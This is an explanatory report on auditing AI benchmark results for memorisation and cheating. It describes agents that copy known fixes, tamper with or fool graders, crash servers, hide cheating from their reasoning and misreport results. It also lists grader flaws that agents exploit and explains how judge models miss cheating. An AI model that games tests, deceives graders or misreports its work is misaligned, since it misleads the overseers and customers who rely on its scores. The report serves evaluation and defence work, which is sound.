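| Classes chosen for | Gain on the original test | Change on the retest | Gain left |
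|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and a large gain | 28.8 | −16.2 | 12.6 |
| Suspicious answers without a large gain | 16.6 | −8.8 | 7.8 |
| A large gain with ordinary answers | 20.6 | +0.5 | 21.1 |
| Random selection (reading and maths combined) | 14.5 | −2.3 | 12.2 |

The last two groups make the result convincing. Scores fell little in the classes with large gains and ordinary answers, even though pupils might have tried less hard on a retest that didn't count, and unusually high scores tend to fall the second time anyway. The maths results were similar but less clear-cut. The school system opened investigations into 29 classrooms.

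Four more classes were retested because of anonymous tips. Their reading scores fell by 6.8 points, although the statistical method would not have selected any of them.

### Problems older than the model

A language model may also have seen the test problems during training, because much of its training text comes from the web, where many test problems and their answers are available. A model's *training cutoff* is the date at which its training data stops. If a model does better on problems from before its cutoff than on equally hard ones from after it, memorisation is a likely reason.

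*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports that models were between 5 and 26 percentage points more accurate on forecasting questions whose outcome was known before their training cutoff. The models' ranking on all 208 questions also differed from their ranking on the 94 whose outcome became known only after every model's cutoff. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.53, where 1 would mean the same order, so a buyer who relied on the full ranking could easily have picked the wrong model.

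Other results are mixed, mainly because old and new problems are rarely equally hard. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), three models scored higher on competition problems from before their cutoffs than on later ones, but for some competitions the difference disappeared or reversed. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which asks AI agents to rediscover published research findings, grouped its tasks by difficulty and found no consistent advantage for older ones. However, the samples were small and the margins of error were large.

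*ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, cites its results as evidence against memorisation because models generally did as well or better on newer items. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, got 76.5% of the newer items right and 59.6% of the older ones. But memorisation cannot explain a 17-point advantage on items the model had never seen, so the newer items were probably easier. If so, memorisation could have raised scores on the older items considerably without showing up in the comparison. The comparison for GPT-5.4 included only three newer items.

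Controlling for other differences can also be misleading. *AssayBench* (2026), which tests how well models predict the results of biological experiments, found that a model's apparent advantage on older experiments largely disappeared after controlling for citation counts. But people write more about highly cited experiments, so those experiments are also more likely to be discussed in the model's training data.

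A model's training cutoff may be unclear. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) describes a model with a stated cutoff of January 2025 that solved a physics exam from July 2025. But the model was released in February 2026, and its developer could have used newer material in later stages of training, which stated cutoffs often don't cover. Some developers state no cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates cutoffs by testing models on dated events, and gives July 2024 for three DeepSeek models with no stated cutoff. It is safer to use only problems published after the model's release, but there may be very few of them. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) notes that some current models have cutoffs as late as June 2026, which leaves only a few months of later tasks.

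### Reworded problems

A tester can rewrite old problems instead of waiting for new ones. In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn each maths problem into a small program that generates new versions with different numbers, names and wording, and calculates the answers. They then compared 16 models on the original and new versions.

With new numbers in the problems from AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, average accuracy fell from 84.5% to 70.3%, and every model did worse. The new numbers might have made the problems harder, so Cheng and colleagues ran the same process on two other sets. Scores did not fall on GSM8K, a widely circulated set of easy problems, or on Beyond-AIME, which is at least as hard as AIME but less widely used. Accuracy on AIME 2025, which had been public for less time, fell about half as much as on AIME 2024. This is strong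 evidence that familiarity with the problems raised the original scores. In some errors, a model used a step that worked for the original numbers but not for the new ones, as if it had partly memorized the solution.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, ran a similar test on programming tasks. They disguised the software projects in SWE-bench Verified by rewording the task descriptions, renaming files and functions, reordering code and rewriting parts of it without changing what it did. Four models then solved 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points fewer tasks. The same disguise did not lower the success rate on tasks from after the models' release, taken from the regularly updated collection that *SWE-rebench* (2025) introduced. The models needed more steps on both sets of disguised tasks, so the extra work alone did not make them fail.

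Small versions of this test are hard to interpret. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models on 100 general-knowledge questions, about 17 per subject. When the questions referred to things indirectly, average accuracy in history fell by 2.1 points, or about two of the roughly 100 history answers the six models gave in total. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) adds that a drop cannot prove memorisation without knowledge of the training data, and that there may be no drop if a model recognises the original problem despite the changes.

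Testers can also compare a model's answers with the official solution, much as Jacob and Levitt looked for improbable answers. *SWE Atlas* did this for successful code and found far less overlap than copying from memory would produce. None of these checks would detect a model that looked up the answer during the test. For that, testers need the record of what the model did.

### Gaming that leaves no break

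Most of these checks look for a contrast between two sides of a threshold, two periods or two groups. When everyone games a measure in the same way, there may be no contrast to find. If every ambulance crew in a country started the clock one minute late, all the response times would shift together and the curve would stay smooth. Jacob and Levitt ranked classes against each other, so if every class had cheated equally, the rankings would have looked normal. A developer that trained its model on many reworded versions of a test could raise its scores on both the original and the disguised problems.

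People can also learn to avoid a check they know about. Bevan and Hood give the extreme example of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who killed at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. A public inquiry recommended statistical monitoring of deaths among doctors' patients. Applied to the historical data, this monitoring would have identified Shipman in 1988. But Shipman could apparently stop killing when he thought he was under suspicion. Bevan and Hood argue that if he had known the threshold, he would probably have stayed below it, while the monitoring would have cast suspicion on many innocent doctors. They recommend adding random visits and leaving some uncertainty about how and when inspectors will check.

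## Reading the record of how a result was produced

An *AI agent* is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Its *trajectory* is the record of its actions and observations in one attempt at a task. If an agent copies a fix from a website instead of working it out, the finished code may look the same, but the trajectory will normally show the visit. Reading trajectories is therefore a form of process audit. A test can produce thousands of long trajectories, so auditors usually use other language models to read most of them, and the quality of the audit depends on how well those models do it.

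### From scan to verdict

In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), Luo, Luu and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, audited 3,810 trajectories from 29 combinations of model and test. In every case, an *automated grader*, a program or model that decides whether a piece of work counts as a success, had given the agent full credit.

An *unearned pass* is an attempt that the grader accepts although the agent did not properly do the intended task. The *integrity gap* is the share of passes that are unearned. A *violation* is an unearned pass with evidence of reward hacking, for which Luo and colleagues set three conditions. The trajectory must show a concrete way of getting round the test or misrepresenting the work. It must also show that the agent knowingly chose to do this, unless the act is deceptive in itself. And the act must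 have affected the grade, or the agent must have meant it to.

The audit has four stages.

1. A fixed program scans the trajectory for warning signs, such as contact with outside websites or changes to files that the grader relies on. These flags only guide the later stages, which cover every passing trajectory whether or not it has a flag.
2. A language model, the primary judge, reads the trajectory, the flags, the grader's output and the submitted work. It labels the pass legitimate, unearned or a violation. A pass counts as legitimate unless there is evidence against it.
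3. An opposing judge challenges the label. If the primary judge accepted the pass, the opposing judge looks for a violation without knowing the earlier verdict. If the primary judge rejected the pass, the opposing judge sees the verdict and the reasons for it, and tests whether the evidence holds up.
4. If the two disagree, another model decides. Such disagreements changed the result in 7.9% of cases.

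In the third stage, an accepted pass gets a fresh reading, but a rejected one goes to a judge that has already seen the case against it, which could make a mistaken accusation harder to overturn.

Two agents committed violations. One had to write tests for a software project, but instead fetched the project's own version of the test file and copied it. The other knew the first six characters of the right answer and invented a constant that made its output start with them. A third agent wrote seven working tests but put them in a new file, although the requirements named an existing one. The grader gave full credit anyway, so the pass was unearned, but nothing suggested that the agent was exploiting the grader. Similarly, at the hypothetical support centre, the 300 queries that staff finished in another queue were unearned resolutions for the software, but not violations.

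The remedy depends on the label. A violation usually calls for closing off a shortcut, whereas an unearned pass with no violation may only need a stricter grader.

### Violation rates on SWE-bench Pro

Of the 196 tasks with violations across all the models, 138 came from the original version of SWE-bench Pro, before the repairs described in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. In each task, an agent tries to fix a real software fault that programmers have already fixed. In some of the tasks, the agent could read the programmers' fix in the project's *version history*, the stored record of changes to its code, or find it online.

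The table counts each task once. The last column gives the violation rates that Luo and colleagues use for comparisons. For Opus 4.7 and Fable 5, these rates leave out some tasks the model passed.

| Model | Tasks tried | Passed | Violations | Other unearned passes | Passes left | Violation rate in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70 | 66 | 22 | 0 | 44 | 24% (12 of 49) |
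| Claude Fable 5 | 70 | 52 | 39 | 0 | 13 | 73% (36 of 49) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70 | 36 | 4 | 0 | 32 | 11% (4 of 36) |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 104 | 2 | 29 | 73 | 2% (2 of 104) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 104 | 71 | 2 | 31 | 68% (71 of 104) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 104 | 96 | 0 | 4 | 92 | 0% (0 of 96) |

Fable 5.1 passed 36 tasks and Fable 5 passed 52, but after removing unearned passes, Fable 5.1 has 32 and Fable 5 has 13. GPT-6 Astra also passed fewer tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol but has about three times as many passes left after the removal. The remaining passes do not measure ability either, because a model that copied a fix might have solved the task without it.

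The choice of tasks affects the violation rates. To compare models from the same company, Luo and colleagues tried to use only tasks that all those models had passed. But a model that stops copying the answer to a task may fail it, and the task then drops out of the calculation. Fable 5.1 failed 13 of the 49 tasks in the comparison, and Fable 5 had committed violations on 12 of those. On the other 36, Fable 5's violation rate is 67%, not 73%, so the fairer comparison is a fall from 67% to 11%. The choice of tasks explains only about 7 points of the drop. It explains even less for Astra, which passed only 8 fewer tasks than Sol but had 71 fewer violations.

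Opus 4.7 had three attempts at each task and Fable 5 had one, and a task counts as a violation if any passing attempt was a violation. The extra attempts probably raised Opus 4.7's violation rate, in which case the real increase from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 was larger than the measured increase.

The table cannot show whether one company's models cheat more than the other's. The Anthropic and OpenAI models worked on different samples of tasks, and different software ran them. The two older OpenAI models also passed all 104 of their tasks, which would be surprising in a typical sample from a hard test.

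It is also unclear why the latest violation rates are so low, because Luo and colleagues used existing runs and did not make sure that every model had the same access to the internet or to version histories. They describe the fall as consistent with less searching for answers, but do not credit it to better training, because blocked access could also have contributed. On other tests, the rates were low even before the latest models. Fable 5 had violations on 1 of 67 tasks in the comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, and on none of 295 on MCP Atlas, which tests the use of online tools.

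### Repairing the task and running it again

Once an auditor knows which flaw allowed a violation, the task's developers can repair it. For each of three repairs, Luo and colleagues repeated the recorded shortcut on the repaired task to see whether it still worked. They then let agents try the task from scratch and audited any new passes in the same way.

In one task, an agent copied the fix from the version history. The fix's identifier also appeared in a settings file, but the testing software never used that entry, so removing it would not have helped. Repairing the task required changing the history that agents could read.

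In another task, three models had to write a technical description of an industrial robot, and each found a published description on the web. They found it in different places, so the repair cut off all outside network access instead of blocking a single address. Each model then made three new attempts, and the only pass was one by Fable 5. The models were therefore much less able to do the task than their earlier passes had suggested.

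The remaining case shows why repeating the old shortcut is a weak test of a repair. The first repair blocked access to the version history, so the recorded shortcut failed. But a readable copy of the protected material remained elsewhere in the test environment, and one of seven new attempts found it. After Luo and colleagues removed that copy, no further attempt reached the material, and one passed legitimately.

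Luo and colleagues use *route closure* to mean that the recorded shortcut no longer works. They use *empirical channel closure* only when no new attempt reaches the protected information by any path. Even then, the result holds only for the agents and number of attempts tested, and three repaired tasks are too few to show how often such repairs succeed. The same distinction applies to the support centre. If it lengthened its timer, fewer queries would time out, but an auditor would need another month of records to see whether false resolutions had come back in a different form.

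### How well did human readers agree?

To check the automated judges, two of the researchers independently labelled 39 trajectories as legitimate or unearned. They agreed on 34, or 87.2%. The study also reports two statistics that adjust for chance agreement, a kappa of 0.25, which is usually considered poor, and a PABAK of 0.74, which is usually considered good.

Chance matters because two careless readers who called nearly everything unearned would also agree most of the time. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far the readers did better than that:

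kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each reader had handed out the same number of each label at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Luo and colleagues report that the same reader was harsher in all five disagreements. Only one set of counts fits both this and the other published figures.

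| | Lenient reader: unearned | Lenient reader: legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh reader: unearned | 33 | 5 |
| Harsh reader: legitimate | 0 | 1 |

The harsh reader called 38 of the 39 passes unearned and the lenient reader 33, so the agreement expected by chance is

p_e = (38/39 × 33/39) + (1/39 × 6/39) = 0.8284,

and kappa is

(0.8718 − 0.8284) / (1 − 0.8284) = 0.25.

The readers had little room to do better than chance, and they covered only a quarter of it.

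*PABAK* (prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa) ignores how often each reader used each label and, with two labels, sets chance agreement at one half. The formula becomes 2p_o − 1, which is 0.74 here. PABAK is the raw agreement on a different scale, so it can't fall merely because nearly all the cases are of one kind.

Both figures are correct. PABAK is high because the readers usually gave the same label. The low kappa is a sign that the sample barely tested whether they could tell a legitimate pass from an unearned one. Six passes were legitimate according to at least one reader, and the readers agreed on only one of those.

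The sample also differs from the full set. The automated judges found something wrong in about 9% of passed tasks, so a random sample of 39 would have contained about four unearned passes instead of 33 or more. When the readers also had to separate violations from other unearned passes, agreement fell to 31 of 39, but kappa rose to 0.54 because the labels were spread more evenly, which made chance agreement less likely.

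The automated judges gave the same three-way label as the humans in all 31 of those cases, of which 30 were unearned and one was legitimate. The comparison leaves out the eight cases on which the humans disagreed, which were presumably the hardest. It suggests that the judges can recognise clear cases of cheating, but with only one legitimate case, it can't show how often they mistake an honest agent's work for cheating.

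### Why one audit found 0.1% and another 63%

In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman published an audit by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST. They reported how often models succeeded by cheating. On Cybench, a set of computer security puzzles, models did so in 0.3% of attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, they succeeded by looking up newer versions of the code in 0.1% of attempts and by tricking the grader in 0.2%. Hamin and Edelman present these figures as lower bounds.

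Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes an audit by Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool. It covered 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting. In 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. When Cursor removed the version histories and blocked almost all internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

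The rates differ partly because CAISI divided by all attempts and Cursor divided by successful ones. But CAISI ran five models on 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks each and found only seven successful cheats in roughly 2,490 attempts. Even if only half of those attempts had succeeded, the rate among successes would be under 0.6%.

Internet access alone does not explain cheating either. CAISI's agents could also reach the internet on SWE-bench Verified, because they had to install software. OpenAI's o3 used this access to read newer code, but did so successfully only twice. Claude Opus 4 looked at later changes in the version history but never at the solution to its task.

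The results depend heavily on the model. When Cursor closed off the same access for Claude Opus 4.6, its SWE-bench Pro score fell by less than 1 point, compared with 14.1 points for the newer Opus 4.8. CAISI's audit covered even older models. But newer models do not always cheat more. Jain found generally smaller gaps for GPT models, and Luo and colleagues found no violations by GPT-6 Astra on SWE-bench Pro.

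The amount of cheating also depends on the test and the instructions. Opus 4.8 lost 14.1 points on SWE-bench Pro and 9.1 on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers more programming languages. CAISI's rate was much higher, at 4.8%, on its private version of CVE-Bench, where agents must exploit a particular security flaw. Several models passed by crashing the server, and a few badly designed tasks accounted for many of the cases. Jain saw more attempts to cheat when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping.

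Finally, the auditors used different methods. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes three language models that scored each trajectory against a list of known kinds of cheating, with access to the original grade and the intended solution. CAISI then had people confirm the successful cheats, which guards against false accusations but not missed cases. Cursor's automated auditor was not shown whether an attempt had passed, so a good result could not influence its labels, but Jain reports no human check of them. Nobody has run both audits on the same trajectories, so it is unclear exactly how much each cause contributes to the gap.

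The two Cursor figures also measure different things. If 63% of the successes were retrieved fixes, they made up about 55 points of the 87.1% score, yet closing off access lowered the score by only 14 points. The model could apparently have solved around three-quarters of those tasks without the retrieved fix. The 14-point drop is therefore a better estimate of how much the access inflated the score, though the 63% is useful for judging how far to trust the passes as evidence of independent work. The drop is still only an estimate, because the restrictions may also have blocked legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation.

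Each auditor has an interest in the result. Cursor competes with the developers whose models it audited, and Jain's post recommends private tests such as Cursor's own CursorBench. But Cursor's model, Composer 2.5, lost the most on SWE-bench Pro, falling from 74.7% to 54.0%, and a company has little reason to invent a drop in its own score. Scale AI created SWE-bench Pro, so it was exposing flaws in its own test. But it also sells data and evaluation services, and the conclusion that tests need constant maintenance suits its business. CAISI is a government body with nothing to sell, but it was auditing its own past evaluations, and low rates of cheating reflect well on them.

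### One model, three scores

Auditors who find cheating still have to decide how to score it. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software.

METR was trying to measure the model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the model can complete half the time. Length here means how long the task would take a person. R&D World gives the three estimates, and *When Benchmarks Become Adversarial* (Vaughan, 2026) gives the range for the lowest one.

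| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. A customer comparing the two models could see little difference or a very large one, depending on the scoring rule.

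Counting a cheat as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes that it could have. Cursor's results suggest that the truth often lies between the two. Discarding the attempts assumes that the discarded tasks resemble the others. Transformer reports that the discarded tasks included some of the most informative ones, which is why the range became so wide. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

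OpenAI gave METR access to the model, including its unedited written reasoning. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. The published result is unflattering, so their review evidently did not block criticism, but outsiders cannot tell whether it changed anything else.

### Asking the model whether it cheated

Asking a model whether it broke the rules would take much less work than reading the record. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of this idea, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. It covers security tasks in which a model must find a hidden string of characters by attacking a simulated system, under rules that limit what it may attack and how. AISI used a language model to look for actions outside those limits, and checked its results against cases that people had identified by hand.

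The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models tried to cheat at least some of the time, and gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. That rate counts attempts, so it is not comparable with CAISI's count of successful cheats. CAISI found that failed attempts were much more common than successful ones. AISI saw no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat, and suspects that the details of its training matter more.

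The models' own accounts were unreliable. When AISI asked what they had done, the models did not consistently admit to the attempts, and they described the attempts as wrong less than half the time. Some acknowledged the action but called it permitted, which AISI says may have been a real misunderstanding of the rules. A denial would therefore not be evidence that nothing happened, though an auditor could use an admission as a lead.

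AISI also examined the models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes while it works. This reasoning often did not mention the cheating. Claude Opus 4.7, which sets how much reasoning it writes, rarely wrote any for the cheating action. In other cases, a model wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

Agents also misreport ordinary results. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' claims with the logged results in 119 attempts at research tasks, such as improving a chip design. Only 16% to 29% of the claimed improvements were real. Most of the other claims may well have been careless rather than dishonest, but either kind would mislead an organisation that relied on agents' own progress reports.

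### What trajectories leave out

A trajectory contains only what the testing software recorded. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it could not analyse it. In Shi and colleagues' study, models whose records left out their reasoning scored lower on one of the measures of sound research because there was less evidence of what their experiments were for. A comparison between models may therefore partly reflect how much each developer discloses.

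Some kinds of fabrication leave a convincing record. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) trace where each value in an agent's answer came from. Their method usually counts a number as computed if it appears in a program's output. But an agent can invent a number and write a program that prints it, and Sediqin and colleagues acknowledge that their method could miss this.

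In three other checks, they run the grader again on the saved work, compare the agent's claim of success with the result, and repeat the task five times. On professional tasks from a test called Agents' Last Exam, only 19 of 84 passes (22.6%) cleared all four checks. The agents did not necessarily cheat on the other 65, because a pass could also fail if the grader gave a different result the second time or the agent could not repeat its success.

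The automated judges make mistakes too, and long trajectories seem to be harder for them. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as detectors of reward hacking, and the best two were about 93% accurate overall. But the four strongest models that completed every test were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on trajectories with many steps and tools than on other material. The share of reward hacking they caught fell even more, by 24.7 to 28.4 points, so the main problem was missed cases rather than false accusations. The two kinds of material also differed in other ways, and most of the detectors were small, cheap models, so the size of the drop may not apply to stronger judges.

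Judges may also be biased, as Quan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models favour their own output. In one of the repaired tasks, Luo and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra as judges, and the same companies made the models under audit. Using judges from both companies may limit this bias, but people still need to check a sample of the verdicts, including those that cleared the agent.

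Intent is the hardest thing to establish. CAISI's *Background* argues that it does not matter for measurement, because a score is invalid if the agent bypassed what the evaluator meant to test, whatever the agent understood. AISI likewise uses "cheating" without implying an intent to deceive. Sediqin and colleagues call a report of success false if it contradicts the result, whether or not the agent knew it was false. Luo and colleagues count something as a violation only if it was intentional, and they usually have to infer intent from what the agent wrote or did. For instance, the agent that copied the test file had asked for the "verbatim" source.

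A count of violations can therefore fall because a model explains itself less, since an agent that silently opens a file containing the answer leaves weaker evidence of intent than one that announces its plan. This is a reason to report the whole integrity gap. GPT-5.1 Codex had a violation rate of only 2% on SWE-bench Pro, but another 29 of its 104 passes were unearned, which brought its gap to 30%. GPT-6 Astra's gap was only 4%, so a shift from open to silent cheating is unlikely to explain its lack of violations, unless the judges also missed the silent cases.

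## Scoring the same work by an independent standard

The trajectory audits checked whether the agent had earned its passes from an automated grader. But a grader can also misjudge honest work, by failing good solutions or passing bad ones, and it can apply a standard that nobody outside the test would use. An auditor can test the grader itself, or have someone judge the same work by a standard that the system was not tuned to meet.

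### How a faulty grader changes a reported gain

Let p be the share of a system's work that is really correct, s the share of correct work that the grader accepts, and f the share of wrong work that it accepts. The reported pass rate is

r = ps + (1 − p)f.

Suppose s is 90% and f is 10%. A system that is right 40% of the time scores 42%, and one that is right 60% of the time scores 58%. Both scores are close to the true rates because the two kinds of error nearly cancel, even though the grader misjudges a tenth of the work. The reported gain is 16 points, while the real gain is 20. As long as s and f stay the same, the reported gain equals the real gain multiplied by (s − f), so the reported gain can never be larger than the real one.

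A false gain therefore requires s or f to change. Suppose a new version finds weak spots in the grader and f rises from 10% to 30%. If the system is still right only 40% of the time, its reported score rises from 42% to 54%. A change in s can also produce a false gain, for instance when a system learns the exact form of answer that the grader accepts. An auditor needs both error rates for the old and new versions.

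### Tests that reject correct work

SWE-bench grades a repair by running tests, which are small programs, on the repaired software. Some tests should fail before the repair and pass after it, and others check that the rest of the software still works. The model does not see the tests. To build SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 of them.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI chose tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description did not mention. For example, one test required a function with a particular name, so a correct repair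 that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. In one such task, the description covered one fault and the tests covered three.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks. OpenAI picked tasks that a model often failed, and those are more likely to have faulty tests. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the full benchmark of 500. That is a minimum, since 362 tasks were not audited, but it is already above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had considered likely.

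Tests that reject correct work matter to someone looking for inflated gains because they lower the score of a model that has not seen the answers and so favour one that has. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning named the parameter and the software release in which it might have appeared. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly measured exposure to the benchmark during training. It stopped reporting the scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro.

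A few months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and OpenAI had them reviewed in two ways. In the first review, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five software engineers reviewed each task, and 249 tasks, or 34.1%, were judged broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged. The engineers could also consult the filter's analysis after forming their own view, so their count is not fully independent of it.

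This time, some tests were too strict, while others checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass. In 9.4% of all tasks, the engineers chose thin testing as the problem more often than any other, but the agents' review chose it in only 4.1%. An auditor who leaves the job to AI agents may therefore miss many of the faults that inflate a score.

### Tests that accept wrong work

A direct way to measure f is to submit work known to be wrong. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had a language model write deliberately incorrect repairs for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and ran the official tests on them. In 14 tasks (28.5%), at least one wrong repair passed. This happened in the first round for nine tasks, and for the other five after the model had seen why its earlier attempts failed.

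For those 49 tasks, the figure is a minimum, because a more capable model might have found other wrong repairs that pass. It is a poor estimate for the whole benchmark because the tasks came from only two of its 12 software projects, and even a random sample of 49 would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18% to 42%.

Rajan also looked at whether real models benefit. Across 134 sets of published results, models scored 25.6 points higher on the 14 weak tasks than on the other 35, and 14.1 points higher after an adjustment for human developers' difficulty ratings. Rajan takes this as a sign that models submit wrong answers that pass. The evidence is weaker than the number of results implies, because they all cover the same 49 tasks. If the 14 weak tasks happen to be easy, adding more models cannot correct for it. The adjustment removed nearly half of the difference, and a finer difficulty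 rating might remove more.

Repairing a weak grader can introduce new faults. Rajan asked a language model to write extra tests for 11 tasks, and a second model, acting as judge, approved the result for 10 of them. When Rajan ran the new tests on the known correct solutions, 65 of the 105 tests failed, so they would have rejected a correct answer. Without those tests, only 3 of the 11 tasks counted as repaired, though further attempts raised this to 9. Anyone who changes a grader can run the same check with one solution known to be right and one known to be wrong.

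### Looking for flaws before using a test

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, an AI system that examines a whole test before anyone relies on it. BenchJack maps how the test runs and where the grader handles anything an agent could have changed. It compares the design with eight classes of flaw that Wang and colleagues drew from past incidents. Then it tries to get a high score without doing any of the tasks, using only the information and actions an agent would have in an ordinary run.

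| Flaw class | What it means |
|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent works in the same environment as the grader and could alter it |
| Answers within reach | The agent can find the reference solution |
| Submitted material run as code | The grader executes something that the agent supplied |
| Persuadable judge | Text in the submission can sway a language model that grades it |
| Loose matching | The grader looks for expected words instead of a correct answer |
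| Gaps in the scoring logic | A result easier than the intended one earns full marks |
| Trust in unverified output | The grader relies on results that the agent could have changed |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has access that the task does not require |

On ten popular tests for AI agents, BenchJack reported 219 flaws and got near-perfect scores on nine of the tests without solving any tasks. The number of flaws matters less than how many tasks each one affects, because one flaw that affects every task is enough to make a test's score meaningless. Most of the flaws affected either a single task or every task in the test.

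Wang and colleagues then had another AI agent repair the tests. The repairs stopped nearly all the original shortcuts, but a second BenchJack search found new ones. The repairs cut the share of vulnerable tasks by more than half on only four tests. More rounds of search and repair brought that share below 10% on those four, and to zero on two. The other tests had deeper problems, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process, and Wang and colleagues argue that fixing these requires a new design.

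BenchJack shows that gaming is possible, not that it has happened. Luo and colleagues found no violations by GPT-6 Astra in the passes they audited on SWE-bench Pro, one of the nine benchmarks. The kind of fault also matters. Wang and colleagues cite OpenAI's February audit as evidence that over half of the sampled tests accept wrong solutions, but that audit mainly found tests that reject correct ones.

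### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses tests that contradict the task description to measure how often models exploit a grader. Suppose the description implies that a function should return 2 for a certain input. In one version, the test requires 3. In another, the tests require both 2 and 3 for the same input. The agent is told to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is wrong. An honest agent should score zero, so a pass is evidence of gaming that can be detected without reading the trajectory.

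This works only if the tasks really are impossible. A language model wrote the altered tests, so Zhong and colleagues checked, for the tasks taken from SWE-bench, that both the original correct repair and the unrepaired software failed them. They discarded 8.8% of the tasks with one altered answer and 3.4% of those with contradictory tests. They could not run this check on the simpler tasks from LiveCodeBench, because that set of programming problems has no standard solutions.

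GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered answer, but only 2.9% of the equivalent LiveCodeBench tasks. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, it passed 54% under strict instructions, 66% under looser ones, and 9% when it could flag the problem for a human and stop. The option to stop made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, changing only the instructions cut GPT-5's pass rate from 92% to 1%.

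Hiding the tests from the agents brought the rate close to zero, but it also lowered their scores on the ordinary tasks. Most of the few remaining passes seem to have come from agents that wrote code to handle unexpected requirements, so a pass does not quite prove gaming. An auditor also cannot subtract these rates from a model's ordinary score, because they measure what a model does when it has no honest way to succeed, and most real tasks can be completed honestly.

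Because almost every pass is known to be gaming, the design can also test the automated judges that read trajectories. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 caught 86% to 89% of the cases on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. In one missed case, the agent justified the wrong behaviour as "backward compatibility" and the judge accepted the excuse. Newer judges may do better.

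Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted shortcuts, such as a hidden file with the solution, in text-based games that models could still play honestly. They automatically recorded whether a model used the shortcuts. The average rate across 12 models was 17.2%, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. A model's rate for one shortcut did not predict its rate for another. GLM-5.1, for example, read its opponent's private instructions in 60% of runs but tampered with the opponent's input in only 5.7%.

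Harder games led to more cheating in that study, whereas Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of easy tasks. The results may be compatible. A harder game makes an honest win less likely without making the planted shortcut harder, while in a complicated software project the shortcut itself takes more work.

The invented support centre could use the same idea. An auditor could send the software test queries it has no power to settle, such as a request for a refund that only a manager can approve. If the software marks any of them as resolved without passing them on, those resolutions are false.

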